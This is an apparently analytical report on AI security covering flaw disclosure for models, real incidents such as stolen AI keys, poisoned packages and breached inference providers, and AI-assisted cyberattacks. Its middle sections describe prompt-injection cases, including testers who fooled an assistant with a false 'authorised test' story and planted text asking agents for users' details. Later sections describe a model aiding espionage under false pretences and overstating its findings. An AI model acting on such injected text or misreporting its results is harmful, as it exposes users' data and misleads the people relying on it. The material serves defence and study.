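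Outsiders can do this, but they need to show more than one bad answer, because everyone expects a model to make mistakes. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) compares a model to a spam filter. A report that the filter missed one email is almost useless to the filter's maker, but a report of an easy way to get any email past it is valuable. Cattell therefore wants a flaw report to include statistical proof.

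Cattell concludes that AI security needs permanent programmes for receiving such reports, with bounties and better model cards, and that accepted reports should become new evaluations. He compares this to the rules for medical devices, which he says are vague about testing before release but detailed about how makers must handle reports of flaws afterwards. He would keep red teaming as part of pre-release testing. Although the chapter's heading is insulting about exercises of this kind, Cattell has spent years organising them, and he is proposing to reform AI security.

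He also sets a modest goal of making any break "expensive and short lived". This standard makes sense for a chatbot that occasionally says something awful, but it is less reassuring for an agent that can send money, because even a short-lived break may last long enough to empty an account.

Defining flaws by the model card also gives developers a reason to promise very little. Cattell and colleagues give "This is an LLM with no protections" as an example of an acceptable statement of scope. They suggest requiring a model's card to cover any common use of the model, and having an independent panel settle disputes between developers and the people who report flaws. But developers would have to agree to both safeguards, and those with the vaguest cards would have the least reason to agree.

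### A flaw report with statistics

According to Shea-Blymyer, OLMo's card said that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. If a tester asks 20 such questions and the model answers one, the result doesn't contradict the card. A model that refuses exactly 95% of these questions has about a 64% chance of answering at least one of the 20 (1 − 0.95²⁰).

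Now suppose that the tester writes 200 toxic questions about left-handed people, and the model refuses 180 of them, or 90%. The tester can calculate a confidence interval, which is a range of true refusal rates that would fit this result reasonably well. The usual approximate formula for a 95% confidence interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the refusal rate in the sample and n is the number of questions. With p = 0.9 and n = 200, the interval is 0.9 ± 0.042, or roughly 86% to 94%. The whole range is below the 95% on the card, so the tester has good evidence that the claim is false for questions about left-handed people. (The interval's 95% is a convention and has nothing to do with the refusal rate on the card.)

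Sample size matters a lot. If the model refused 18 of 20 questions, the rate would still be 90%, but the interval would run from about 70% to 97%, using a version of the formula that works better for small samples. That result would not refute the card's claim. But 20 questions can be enough when a model fails badly. If it refused only 10, the interval would be about 30% to 70%. This helps explain why Shea-Blymyer needed only 20 prompts, since OLMo went along with his invented laws so readily.

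The formula assumes that the questions are a fair sample of the kind the card describes. A tester who tried 2,000 questions and reported only the worst 200 could discredit almost any model. At DEF CON the software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't hide their failed attempts, but a stranger who emails a company might. Asking one question 200 times doesn't produce a fair sample either, because it only measures how the model handles that question.

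The developer can also dispute the sample. Suppose the card's claim covers ten groups equally, and the model refuses 96% of questions about each of the nine groups other than left-handed people. Its overall refusal rate is then 95.4%, so the claim is true even though the model does worse on questions about left-handed people. Shea-Blymyer asks whether such a result should change the card, which can't be decided by formula. AI Village had warned before the event that "Lying with statistics is possible on both sides."

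Some flaws don't need statistical proof. If one prompt makes an assistant hand over another customer's files, the company should fix the problem whether the prompt works 90% of the time or 2%. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that some failures are unacceptable even once. Statistical proof is therefore much more useful for claims about how often a model misbehaves than for deciding whether an attacker can do serious damage.

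### Disclosure and the CVE catalogue

Cattell's proposal adapts coordinated disclosure, the software industry's existing system for handling reports from outsiders. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and gives it time to fix the problem, often 90 days, before telling the public. Many companies promise not to sue researchers who follow their rules, and some also pay bug bounties.

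The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which dates from 1999, numbers software flaws so that people can tell when they are talking about the same one. Software companies can apply to number the flaws in their own products, while MITRE, which manages the catalogue, handles disputes. The US National Vulnerability Database then adds the products affected, the type of weakness and a severity score. Customers can use this information to decide which patches to install first.

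Models fit this system poorly. CVE defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, so a hiring model's bias against women doesn't count. A model may also give a bad answer only one time in 30, whereas a program either contains a faulty line of code or doesn't. Many models run only on their developers' servers, so customers have no patch to install, and the developer can change a model without telling anyone, leaving researchers unable to reproduce the flaw.

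Cattell and colleagues therefore proposed a parallel catalogue of "Common Flaws and Exposures". *Building Trust* (2024) took up the idea later that year and proposed that a neutral body assign the numbers. A second catalogue would need a lot of staff. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each of the 200 DEF CON reports to a small peer review, and they had lawyers and other specialists to help. The AI Village pointed out that the National Vulnerability Database was already struggling to keep up with ordinary reports. Since then, AI tools have begun finding many more bugs.

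CVE can handle AI flaws that lead to a conventional security failure. Cattell and colleagues found two early examples. One flaw let an attacker run code through an LLM. The other, in an email filter from the security company Proofpoint, revealed enough information for researchers to copy its model. But the weakness in Cylance's antivirus model, which let malware pass as harmless, received a public warning and no CVE number. The reason for treating it differently from the Proofpoint flaw is unclear.

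Many "AI" entries in the catalogue don't involve a model. Pwn2Own, a hacking contest organised by Trend Micro, added an AI category in Berlin in 2025. Its first AI findings included a memory error in the Redis database and a flaw in Nvidia software for running programs in isolated containers (Trend Micro, 2026). AI systems depend on both products, but a security engineer would fix these bugs the same way if no AI were involved. CISA's argument for putting AI flaws in the catalogue works well for bugs like these.

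### What AI companies will accept

A researcher who finds a flaw in a model also needs somewhere to report it. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) searched for the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies from Gartner's product lists. They checked company websites, bounty platforms and security.txt, a standard file where websites can post details for reporting flaws. They found policies or contact details for 168 companies, searched these for AI terms and read the surrounding text. Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws, so 82% of the 264 had no policy specific to AI.

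The 82% includes the 36% of companies that had no public channel for reporting any kind of flaw, which is a more basic failing than not mentioning AI. The rest had a channel and might accept an AI flaw under their general rules. For example, Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has a policy that doesn't mention AI, yet it has fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. Companies that develop models were more likely to mention AI, at 48%. The overall figure may have improved since the study ended in August 2025, because companies were still adding AI rules at that point.

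The policies that do mention AI disagree about what counts. The table shows how many accepted or excluded some of the main kinds of flaw:

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model (extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small, but companies usually accept a flaw when someone could use it to steal something or get into a system, and often reject it when the result is only bad text. Google excludes jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent fully. OpenAI says that problems with a model's behaviour "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Under rules like these, most of what people did at DEF CON in 2023 would not have earned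 a payment.

Piao and colleagues see two ways to interpret this. The first is that stolen data is equally bad whether the thief used SQL injection or prompt injection, so companies don't need special rules for AI. Most companies act as though they believe this. The second is that the people who fix software can't fix models, as suggested by the several companies that send reports about model behaviour to a separate address. The second view has a downside for the public. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents linked to these companies in a public database, but only 5% of the companies accept reports about these problems. News coverage probably inflates the 41%, though, since reporters are more likely to cover a racist chatbot than a leaked password.

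The study found 33 bounty programmes that published their rewards for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same as for other flaws of equal severity, nine usually paid more and four paid less. Anthropic has expanded its programme to pay for ways around its models' safeguards. OpenAI accepts reports about model behaviour through a separate channel but doesn't pay for them.

### Exercises and reporting since 2024

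The AI Village was also dissatisfied with the 2024 exercise. It said both events had brought in new people, but developers couldn't easily use the findings in large numbers. It had also discovered that some of the evaluations behind OLMo's card were faulty. For example, if an evaluation's code counts every answer containing "I'm sorry" as a refusal, it will miss cases where a model apologises and then answers anyway. The third exercise, planned for DEF CON in 2025, therefore offered bounties for finding errors and gaps in evaluations. The AI Village programme for August 2026 listed demonstrations, a hacking contest and posters on attacks against agents, but no fourth Generative Red Team.

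Other organisers have run much larger contests. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) describes one on Gray Swan's public platform in which participants got every AI agent they attacked to violate its rules. They produced 60,000 violations, about one for every 25 chats. Between 15% and 50% of the attacks also worked on other models.

NIST analysed a later Gray Swan competition and found that attacks that beat the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A report to the maker of a strong model could therefore help the makers of weaker ones, if it were shared. However, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that AI developers share flaw reports with competitors, so a researcher who wants to warn five companies generally has to contact all five.

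Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Only three systems let people report anonymously, and many of the AI researchers the team spoke to didn't know where to report a flaw. The team concluded that AI flaw reporting was "decades behind" software flaw reporting.

They built a shared form, also called FLARE-AI, with advice from 49 experts at organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It has only six required fields and can send one report to several developers, security agencies and databases. It first asks whether the flaw has caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the form directs the person to the proper authorities, because even keeping the evidence may be illegal. Several organisations have agreed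 to receive reports this way, but Longpre and colleagues have yet to measure whether the form leads people to report more flaws or developers to fix them faster.

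## Security incidents at organisations that use AI

A company deciding where to spend money wants to know about actual attacks on AI systems as well as the possible ones described in flaw reports. In August 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranked prompt injection as the biggest risk to LLM applications for the third year in a row. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that, according to OWASP, prompt injection wouldn't have made the top ten based on recorded incidents alone.

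Most of the well-documented harm in 2026 came from stolen keys, poisoned software packages and other kinds of failure that security teams already knew about. Criminals have also started using prompt injection, but its damage is much harder to measure.

### How OWASP made its list

The 2026 edition was the first for which OWASP analysed a collection of real incidents, as the security vendor Invicti (2026) points out. OWASP took 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and collections of AI harms, and 6,639 had enough detail to classify. According to Cyber Security News, a vote among practitioners counted for about 75% of the ranking and the incidents for about 25%.

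With these weights, a strong vote can outweigh almost any number of incidents. Suppose each risk gets one score out of 100 from the vote and another from the incidents. A risk that scores 100 in the vote and 5 on incidents gets about 76 points overall, while one that scores 60 in the vote and 100 on incidents gets only 70. OWASP may have combined the two scores differently, but the list is still mainly a survey of what practitioners worry about.

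OWASP says few clean exploits reach a public database because "teams fight injection hard". This could be true, but the same argument could explain away any lack of evidence for a feared attack, and test results count against it. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, still finds prompt injection to be a primary way to attack the corporate AI systems it tests. If most companies were holding injection off, professional testers would presumably succeed with it less often. Public databases may instead show few exploits because criminals have had easier options.

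The databases are also a weak source on prompt injection. Flaws in models don't fit well into the CVE catalogue, and collections of AI harm include accidents. Misinformation was among the most common risks in OWASP's incident data, and a chatbot can produce it without being attacked. The incident count is therefore a poor measure of how often people attack AI systems.

The vote and the data matched much more closely on the second risk, disclosure of sensitive information. The third, excessive agency, rose from sixth place. It means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires, which is also what makes prompt injection dangerous. OWASP's main advice on injection is to assume attackers will eventually get past the model and to limit what the model can do afterwards, much as the NCSC recommends.

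### Stolen access to models

The largest bills came from LLMjacking, in which a thief steals a company's key to a paid AI service and runs models at the company's expense. The thief doesn't need to fool a model. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Mandiant responded to several such incidents in 2026, at financial, retail, technology and transport companies. Some victims incurred more than $100,000 in charges in a day, and some bills reached $1 million before the attackers lost access.

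Google's researchers traced some of the stolen access to services that resell it. One of these, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of the most advanced models, while comparable legitimate subscriptions cost $100 to $250. A thief who supplied Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. Jet Night would have to sell more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to cover that bill. The researchers concluded that it can only make a profit with stolen keys.

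Attackers usually got in with a stolen cloud credential, such as a service account key or a GitHub access token. One group collected keys that developers had left in public code on GitHub, then tested them with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts.

hrbrmstr (2026), in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, watched a similar thief at work. The researcher runs a set of honeypots, which are fake computers meant to attract attackers, and had left files on them containing what looked like Amazon cloud credentials. Over six days, machines rented from Google stole 53 of these. Within ten seconds of each theft, they tried to use the credentials on the cheapest text-generating model that Amazon sells. The thief also looked for files where developers keep keys for OpenAI and Anthropic, and pretended to be a series of AI companies' web crawlers.

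The remedies, like the thefts, are ordinary. Red Canary, a security vendor, recommends keys that expire quickly and have limited permissions, along with software that searches code and logs for exposed keys. A spending limit would also help, because losses grow for as long as the thief has access. Thieves have long used stolen cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency, but LLMjacking runs up charges much faster and can cost the victim a large sum in an afternoon. Reviewing the cloud bill once a month, which might have been enough before, is now too infrequent.

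### Poisoned packages and broken servers

Mandiant's (2026) September report on AI risk draws on its investigations and security tests. The most serious case involved an AI coding assistant at a company that sells online software. An attacker took over an active session with the assistant on a developer's computer, and the assistant recommended a software package that the attacker had poisoned. The package installed a program for stealing credentials. The attacker then released a worm, a program that spreads by itself, into about 100 of the company's internal code repositories. The worm stole the secrets stored there and the source code of the company's products. The attacker also poisoned one of the company's own packages, which another employee later installed.

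The assistant was an important part of this attack, but a misleading forum post could have led a developer to install the same package. Mandiant recommends checking every package an AI suggests against an approved list and a cryptographic checksum, which would work just as well for packages a colleague suggests. It also recommends keeping long-lived credentials where the assistant's extensions can't read them, which would have limited the damage once the package was installed.

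Criminals can now also hide ordinary malware in add-ons for AI agents. In February, researchers at VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, found backdoors and password-stealing programs in some of the "skills" that teach the agent OpenClaw to do particular tasks.

Other attackers broke into the software that runs AI models. In November the hosting company NEAR AI (2026) reported that an intruder had exploited a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program for running models, to run code on one of the company's servers. The intruder then reached an older internal system and downloaded the account details of about 100 users, plus chat histories and logs from 18 agents. The intruder could also have watched users' requests as the server processed them, including requests in the company's "confidential" mode. *Protecting the AI Supply Chain From a Growing Wave of Attacks* describes a ransomware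 attack, discovered in July, in which attackers got in through widely used AI development software and destroyed a trained model.

In these cases, the attackers took or destroyed things that only AI users have. But the SGLang flaw was a traditional kind of vulnerability that let a stranger run code on a server. This fits Mandiant's wider data, in which exploiting software vulnerabilities was the most common way into its clients' systems for the sixth year in a row.

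### Two million baited prompts

Companies discover some breaches only when an outsider tells them. The best evidence is an experiment by Dragos, a security company that specialises in industrial systems. Dragos put canary tokens, which are bait that alerts its owner when somebody uses it, into about two million AI prompts (Moore, 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks*). HD Moore, who led the work, is Dragos's chief research officer and created Metasploit, a well-known toolkit for testing break-ins.

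Dragos was interested in what happens to a prompt after a customer sends it. Many customers use a router such as OpenRouter, which passes each request to one of many inference providers, the companies that run the models on their servers. Several companies may handle a prompt, and each can read all of it.

The researchers sent AI providers prompts containing fake secrets from July to November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, explains that these included Amazon cloud keys tied to empty accounts, passwords for remote servers, unique web links and references to private code repositories. Each secret was used only once, in a prompt to one provider, so if someone later tried it, the researchers could tell which prompt had leaked and which provider had received it.

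Dragos found that attackers had been stealing data from three AI providers, beginning in mid-July, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). In the largest breach, the attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred Amazon keys. Within hours, they tried some of the keys, looked for more credentials and attempted to add their own users to the accounts. Dragos says the attackers almost certainly also copied real customers' requests, since the same providers were handling both.

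Many of the leaks didn't involve a break-in. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language summary by the anoni.net community, describes a marketplace where the cheapest seller gets each request. Sellers could switch on logging and keep customers' prompts. Some sellers, apparently individuals on home internet connections, took passwords that researchers had planted and tried them one after another on the researchers' test servers. A Chinese AI lab's systems extracted links from more than half of the prompts the researchers sent to its models. They did the same with about two-thirds of the requests marked for no data collection or "zero data retention", a setting that is supposed to stop a provider from routinely storing prompts.

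A visit to a link is weaker evidence than the use of a planted password, which has no innocent explanation. MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, responded on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them and automatically opened some of them. It said it had switched this off for the routes it had identified, deleted the stored links and found no sign that prompts had reached outsiders in any other way. MiniMax's account may well be true, but it would still mean that a customer's "zero retention" request left data in a log.

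The experiment also missed any thief who read the prompts without using the bait. A spy interested in a company's legal strategy would have no reason to try its Amazon keys. Three is therefore the minimum number of breaches among the providers that Dragos tested, and it can't be used to estimate the share of all providers that attackers have broken into.

### How the providers responded

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) appeared three days after Dragos published its findings. OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (each a particular model at a particular provider), in some cases as a precaution. It said that nobody had broken into OpenRouter itself, notified customers who might be affected, and began adapting Dragos's method to run such tests regularly. A test that a router can repeat every month is probably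 more useful to its customers than another privacy promise from a provider.

OpenRouter also linked to public notices from three providers, Novita, Phala and Together AI, and said that some affected providers had not published one. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) concerns prompts that customers sent in June and July. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the company's AI coding agents put the password to a private repository into public code on GitHub. The repository held samples of customers' prompts that the company had kept for testing. Somebody found the password and downloaded the samples, which included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted.

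This is one of the few cases in which an AI system's mistake caused the breach without an attacker tricking it. Programmers have been publishing passwords on GitHub for years, and companies already use scanners that block such uploads. Together AI needed such a scanner for its agent as much as for its staff.

### Prompt injection outside the laboratory

Mandiant's testers used an injection-style attack on a company's internal AI assistant, which managed code repositories and the software release system. They told the assistant it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it an access token for a GitHub repository they controlled. The company had approved GitHub as a destination, so the assistant was able to copy sensitive code to the testers' repository. Approving only the company's own repositories might have prevented the leak, even though the assistant was fooled.

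That was an authorised demonstration, but Mandiant also has evidence of criminals using prompt injection. In March 2026 it responded to numerous incidents linked to UNC6780, also known as TeamPCP, a group that compromises software other companies depend on. The group stole credentials for AI services and proprietary AI data. Its methods included prompt injection against AI coding assistants and LLM-based security scanners. Scanners are an attractive target because they have to read the attacker's code to judge it. Mandiant describes the injections and the thefts as parts of the same campaign and doesn't report losses from the injections separately.

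In December it emerged that Alibaba Cloud had been putting instructions for AI agents into its replies to customers. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that a developer was using an agent with the company's official command-line tool when ordinary queries began to fail. Some of the replies contained instructions for the agent to send back the user's login name, the address of the project's code and the agent's own operating instructions. Alibaba said this was a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and that it would stop sending such prompts. The developer supplied none of this information, and there is no evidence that any other agent did. But the case casts doubt on advice to let agents trust only known sources, since these instructions came from the customer's own cloud provider.

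Google's researchers mention a smaller abuse, in which people manipulate companies' customer-support chatbots into doing unrelated work, such as writing code. The company pays for the computing, but a few such requests cost it much less than a stolen key would.

More serious attacks may be coming. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools to target agents with indirect prompt injection. The incidents that OWASP collected in early 2026 are less dramatic than its claim of "a clear transition from theoretical risks to real-world exploitation". Claw Times lists two of them. In Grafana, a monitoring product, somebody found a way to extract data through indirect prompt injection. In Flowise, a tool for building LLM applications, attackers were actively exploiting a flaw that let them run code. Real-world exploitation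 had clearly begun for the kind of flaw found in Flowise, but the Grafana finding does not show that anyone stole data.

Schulhoff's observation that nobody had seen a really damaging prompt injection attack needs an update. Criminals now use prompt injection in real campaigns, though nobody has shown how much more money it makes them.

### What failed in each case

The table sorts the main cases. The judgements about controls are rough, because most victims have published few details.

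| Case | What failed | Would an ordinary control have stopped it? | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access resold through Jet Night | Protection of a company's AI keys | Probably, or a spending limit would have reduced the loss | Bill of nearly $1 million |
| Coding assistant at a software company | Checks on a recommended package | Yes, a list of approved packages | Theft of source code and secrets; worm in about 100 repositories |
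| NEAR AI | Code in SGLang | Partly, by isolating the server from other systems | Account details of about 100 users; data from 18 agents |
| Together AI | An AI agent published a password | Yes, a scanner that blocks such uploads | Theft of customers' prompt samples |
| Largest breach found by Dragos | Security at an inference provider | Not by the customer, who could only keep secrets out of prompts | Theft of prompts, almost certainly including real customers' |
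| UNC6780's injections | Coding assistants and scanners followed planted text | Partly, by limiting their access | No separate figure |
| Mandiant's test | An assistant believed a false story | Probably, a narrower list of destinations | None, as the test was authorised |
| Alibaba Cloud | A trusted service sent instructions to agents | Partly, by limiting what agents could read | No data known to have been sent |

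In incidents with documented financial losses or data theft, the main failure was usually in the systems around the model. The harm was either zero or unknown when the central problem was the model's tendency to follow instructions. This supports CISA's advice to secure the surrounding software first.

AI may still have made a difference. Prompts put passwords, source code and private conversations in one place, and customers send those prompts to companies they may never have heard of. A stolen AI key can also be worth more per hour than most other stolen keys. A security team could know all the controls in the table and still fail to apply them because nobody had told it that the marketing department had bought an AI service.

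### Why the record is too short

The three providers in the Dragos experiment didn't know about their breaches, so they couldn't have reported them. A company that does know may still have no duty to tell the public. Privacy laws in many places require notice when somebody steals personal data, but they generally don't cover a large AI bill or the theft of a company's own source code.

Disclosure can also be slow. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that the testing company Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in late July that their models had broken into systems during its tests. The four companies disclosed this separately over the following weeks, with Google last. An incident count made in August would therefore have differed from one made in late September.

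Poor logs hide other cases. The Cloud Security Alliance describes an attacker who found cloud credentials in a public storage folder, checked that the victim wasn't recording its use of AI models, and then ran several of them. The victim could see the charges but would have had trouble finding out what the attacker had asked the models to do.

Prompt injection is especially easy to miss. When an agent sends a file to an approved website, the log shows an authorised program using its own permissions. An investigator would also need the text the agent had read beforehand, and an attacker may since have edited the web page that contained it. The use of stolen keys, by contrast, eventually shows up on an invoice. Some of the apparent difference between the two is therefore probably due to how easy each is to notice.

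### Why it is also too long

Security companies publish most of these accounts, and they rarely publish one that suggests their products are unnecessary. Mandiant's report recommends "always-on, machine-speed defense", which Google sells. The notices from NEAR AI and Together AI deserve more trust in this respect because they embarrassed the companies that wrote them, although both companies had a reason to understate the damage.

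Articles also repeat vendors' statistics without the context needed to interpret them. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?* cites IBM's 2025 finding that 13% of organisations had reported AI-related breaches and that 97% of those lacked proper AI access controls. The 97% means little without the figure for organisations that had no breach. If 95% of those also lacked the controls, the controls might hardly matter. The article then gives $10.22 million as the average cost of a breach in the US. That average covers breaches in general, but a reader could easily mistake it for the cost of an AI incident.

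People can also mistake exposure for harm. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI endpoints open to the internet, only 2% of which had a login check at the web-server level. This is a good reason for a company to look for its own machines on such a list, but it doesn't show how many of the endpoints have been attacked.

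The definition of an AI security incident is also open to question. The $50,000 cloud bill in the title of Pogorelec's article came from a runaway agent. That bill would be hard to distinguish in the accounts from one run up by a thief, but a security team would respond to the two quite differently. Counting them together would make both problems harder to understand.

### How long SQL injection took

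A low number of early incidents doesn't prove that a vulnerability will stay harmless. SQL injection attacks peaked more than a decade after the technique was first described publicly. Willison named prompt injection in 2022. If it followed the same schedule, attacks would peak in the mid-2030s, and the small number of incidents in 2026 would be unsurprising.

However, one precedent is a weak basis for a forecast. The equivalent of those unprotected websites would be millions of agents that read strangers' messages and can spend money or send files. Agents could reach that point sooner than websites did, or companies could restrict them before the attacks become common.

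Adversarial examples are a less worrying precedent for prompt injection, because criminals still hardly use them in their optimised form. But optimised examples take expertise that most criminals lack, and the expertise needed for prompt injection is much closer to that needed for SQL injection. For now, an attacker who can find a working key in a public repository has less need to try prompt injection.

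## Reports of cyberattacks carried out by AI

Criminals and spies can also use AI against targets that have no AI of their own. Reports of these attacks are hard to check because the evidence is usually split between the victim and the company that runs the attacker's model. The victim can see which files the intruder took but often can't tell whether a person or a model chose them. The company can read the prompts but sees little of what happened on the victim's network. Of four much-discussed reports from 2025 and 2026, only one combined both kinds of evidence.

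### The 80% ransomware figure

In April 2025, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) claimed that AI drove 80% of attacks using ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Two of the four authors were from MIT's Sloan business school, and the other two worked for Safe Security, which sells AI-based tools for measuring cyber risk.

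Siegel and colleagues got the exact figure, 80.83% (2,272 of 2,811 attacks), by labelling eight criminal groups as users of AI and counting every attack those groups made in 2024. LockBit made 815 of those attacks and RansomHub made 548. Nothing in the paper indicates that anyone examined the individual attacks for evidence of AI. The figure is therefore the share of attacks made by groups labelled as AI users, and it doesn't show how many of the attacks involved AI.

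The paper also uses the wrong total. It presents 2,811 as the number of all recorded ransomware events, but this is exactly the number of 2024 attacks in another of its tables, which covers only ten groups. The 80.83% is therefore the share of those ten groups' attacks that eight of them carried out. The other two, Play and Medusa, carried out the remaining 539. Even if all eight groups had used AI in every attack, the figure would not measure the share of all ransomware attacks that used AI.

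The evidence for the labels is thin. For four of the eight groups, the paper cites CISA advisories, but *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025) reports that none of them mention AI. For Akira, the paper cites a web page whose title describes the group as "poised" to start AI-driven attacks in 2025. FunkSec is the only group for which the cited page's title says the group used AI, and it made 74 of the attacks, or 2.6%.

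Many of the paper's examples of AI use have simpler explanations. Siegel and colleagues say LockBit's AI launches attacks at night and on weekends, but criminals can schedule attacks for those times without AI. They also describe WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms from 2017, as AI-powered.

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors ransomware groups, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". He wrote that REvil, one of the groups it describes, didn't use AI to set its ransom demands, and that CISA had never said so. Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, objected that a group counted as using AI if it was known to use AI for anything at all, and that the authors never explained how they knew even that. Hutchins had tracked many of the groups professionally and said they didn't use AI. Some had disbanded before 2023, and one had disappeared before the first GPT model came out.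 That affects the paper's examples more than its percentage, since the defunct groups weren't among the eight in the count.

MIT had taken the paper offline by 31 October 2025. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, MIT replaced it with a note that the paper was "being updated based on some recent reviews." Siegel replied that the paper's main points were that ransomware groups were using AI more, that someone should find a way to measure this, and that companies could prepare. This is an odd summary, because the paper had already given a measurement to two decimal places.

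By then the number had been circulating for six months. In September, Sivesind (2025) had written in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI "powered" the 2,272 attacks and that the statistic came from comprehensive real-world data. The press is not solely to blame, because although the paper in places attributed the attacks more cautiously to "threat actors utilizing AI", its title and summary were not cautious at all.

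Beaumont has also said that he has never seen an AI ransomware incident. His testimony is useful, but someone cleaning up after an attack couldn't easily tell whether a chatbot had written the email that started it. As Gooding points out, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, found in 2025 that criminals were using AI to write phishing emails, clone voices and pick out valuable targets. AI therefore probably played some part in some of these ransomware attacks, but Siegel and colleagues had no way of knowing which ones.

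### Anthropic's espionage report

Anthropic had much better evidence about the attackers it reported, because it could read what they asked Claude to do. It detected the GTG-1002 group in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping the operation while banning the group's accounts. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful break-ins.

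The spies built software that divided each attack into small technical jobs and handed them to several copies of Claude. They told Claude they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted through stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from scanning a network to attacking it.

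Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work but doesn't explain how it calculated this. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. The person therefore accounted for at most about 14% of the working time, but they also made the most important decision in that sequence, which was to go ahead, so time is a poor measure of who was in charge.

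Anthropic also argues that the pace of the attack, which reached several operations per second, proves that a model was working autonomously. The pace proves only that the attack was automated, since ordinary scanning software can easily work that fast. The better evidence is presumably in the prompts and Claude's answers, which Anthropic could read but did not publish.

The account is more believable because the company admitted that Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up. Claude claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the spies had to check its results. A company that had invented the story to advertise its model would probably have left this out.

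Critics correctly complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as the addresses and domains of the attackers' servers or digital fingerprints (hashes) of their files, that other companies can search for on their own systems. Anthropic also named no victims and didn't explain how it had tied the group to the Chinese state. A security team that wanted to know whether its organization was one of the 30 targets had to wait for Anthropic to get in touch.

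Anthropic's account suggests a partial reply. Anthropic says the spies relied overwhelmingly on open-source testing tools, so a search for those tools would raise a false alarm at any company that tests its own security. It also says it notified affected organisations and shared information with authorities and industry partners, who may have received details that the public didn't. But none of this explains why the server addresses are missing or lets outsiders check the claim about the Chinese state.

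The evidence the critics demanded also wouldn't have tested the most interesting claim. A list of server addresses can help confirm a break-in, but it can't show whether a person or a model was entering the commands. A few redacted transcripts would have been more useful for that, as would a count of Claude's actions and the share that a person had to correct.

Anthropic has continued to publish such reports. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware research, lists 37 labels similar to GTG-1002 under Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of its models, but the labels don't show how many of these cases were cyberattacks.

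### What AI could do in a controlled test

Researchers can test whether AI can do such work without waiting for an attacker to try it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collects 898 real vulnerabilities in well-known software: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. Academics designed the benchmark, and people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google helped run it on their companies' models.

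For each vulnerability, a model receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The input might only crash the program. The model has two hours to turn the flaw into an exploit that runs unauthorized code. To prove success, it must retrieve a secret that it could not otherwise reach. Another AI agent then reads the record of the attempt to check that the model used the intended flaw rather than a shortcut.

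| Model | Vulnerabilities exploited | Share of 898 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0.8% |
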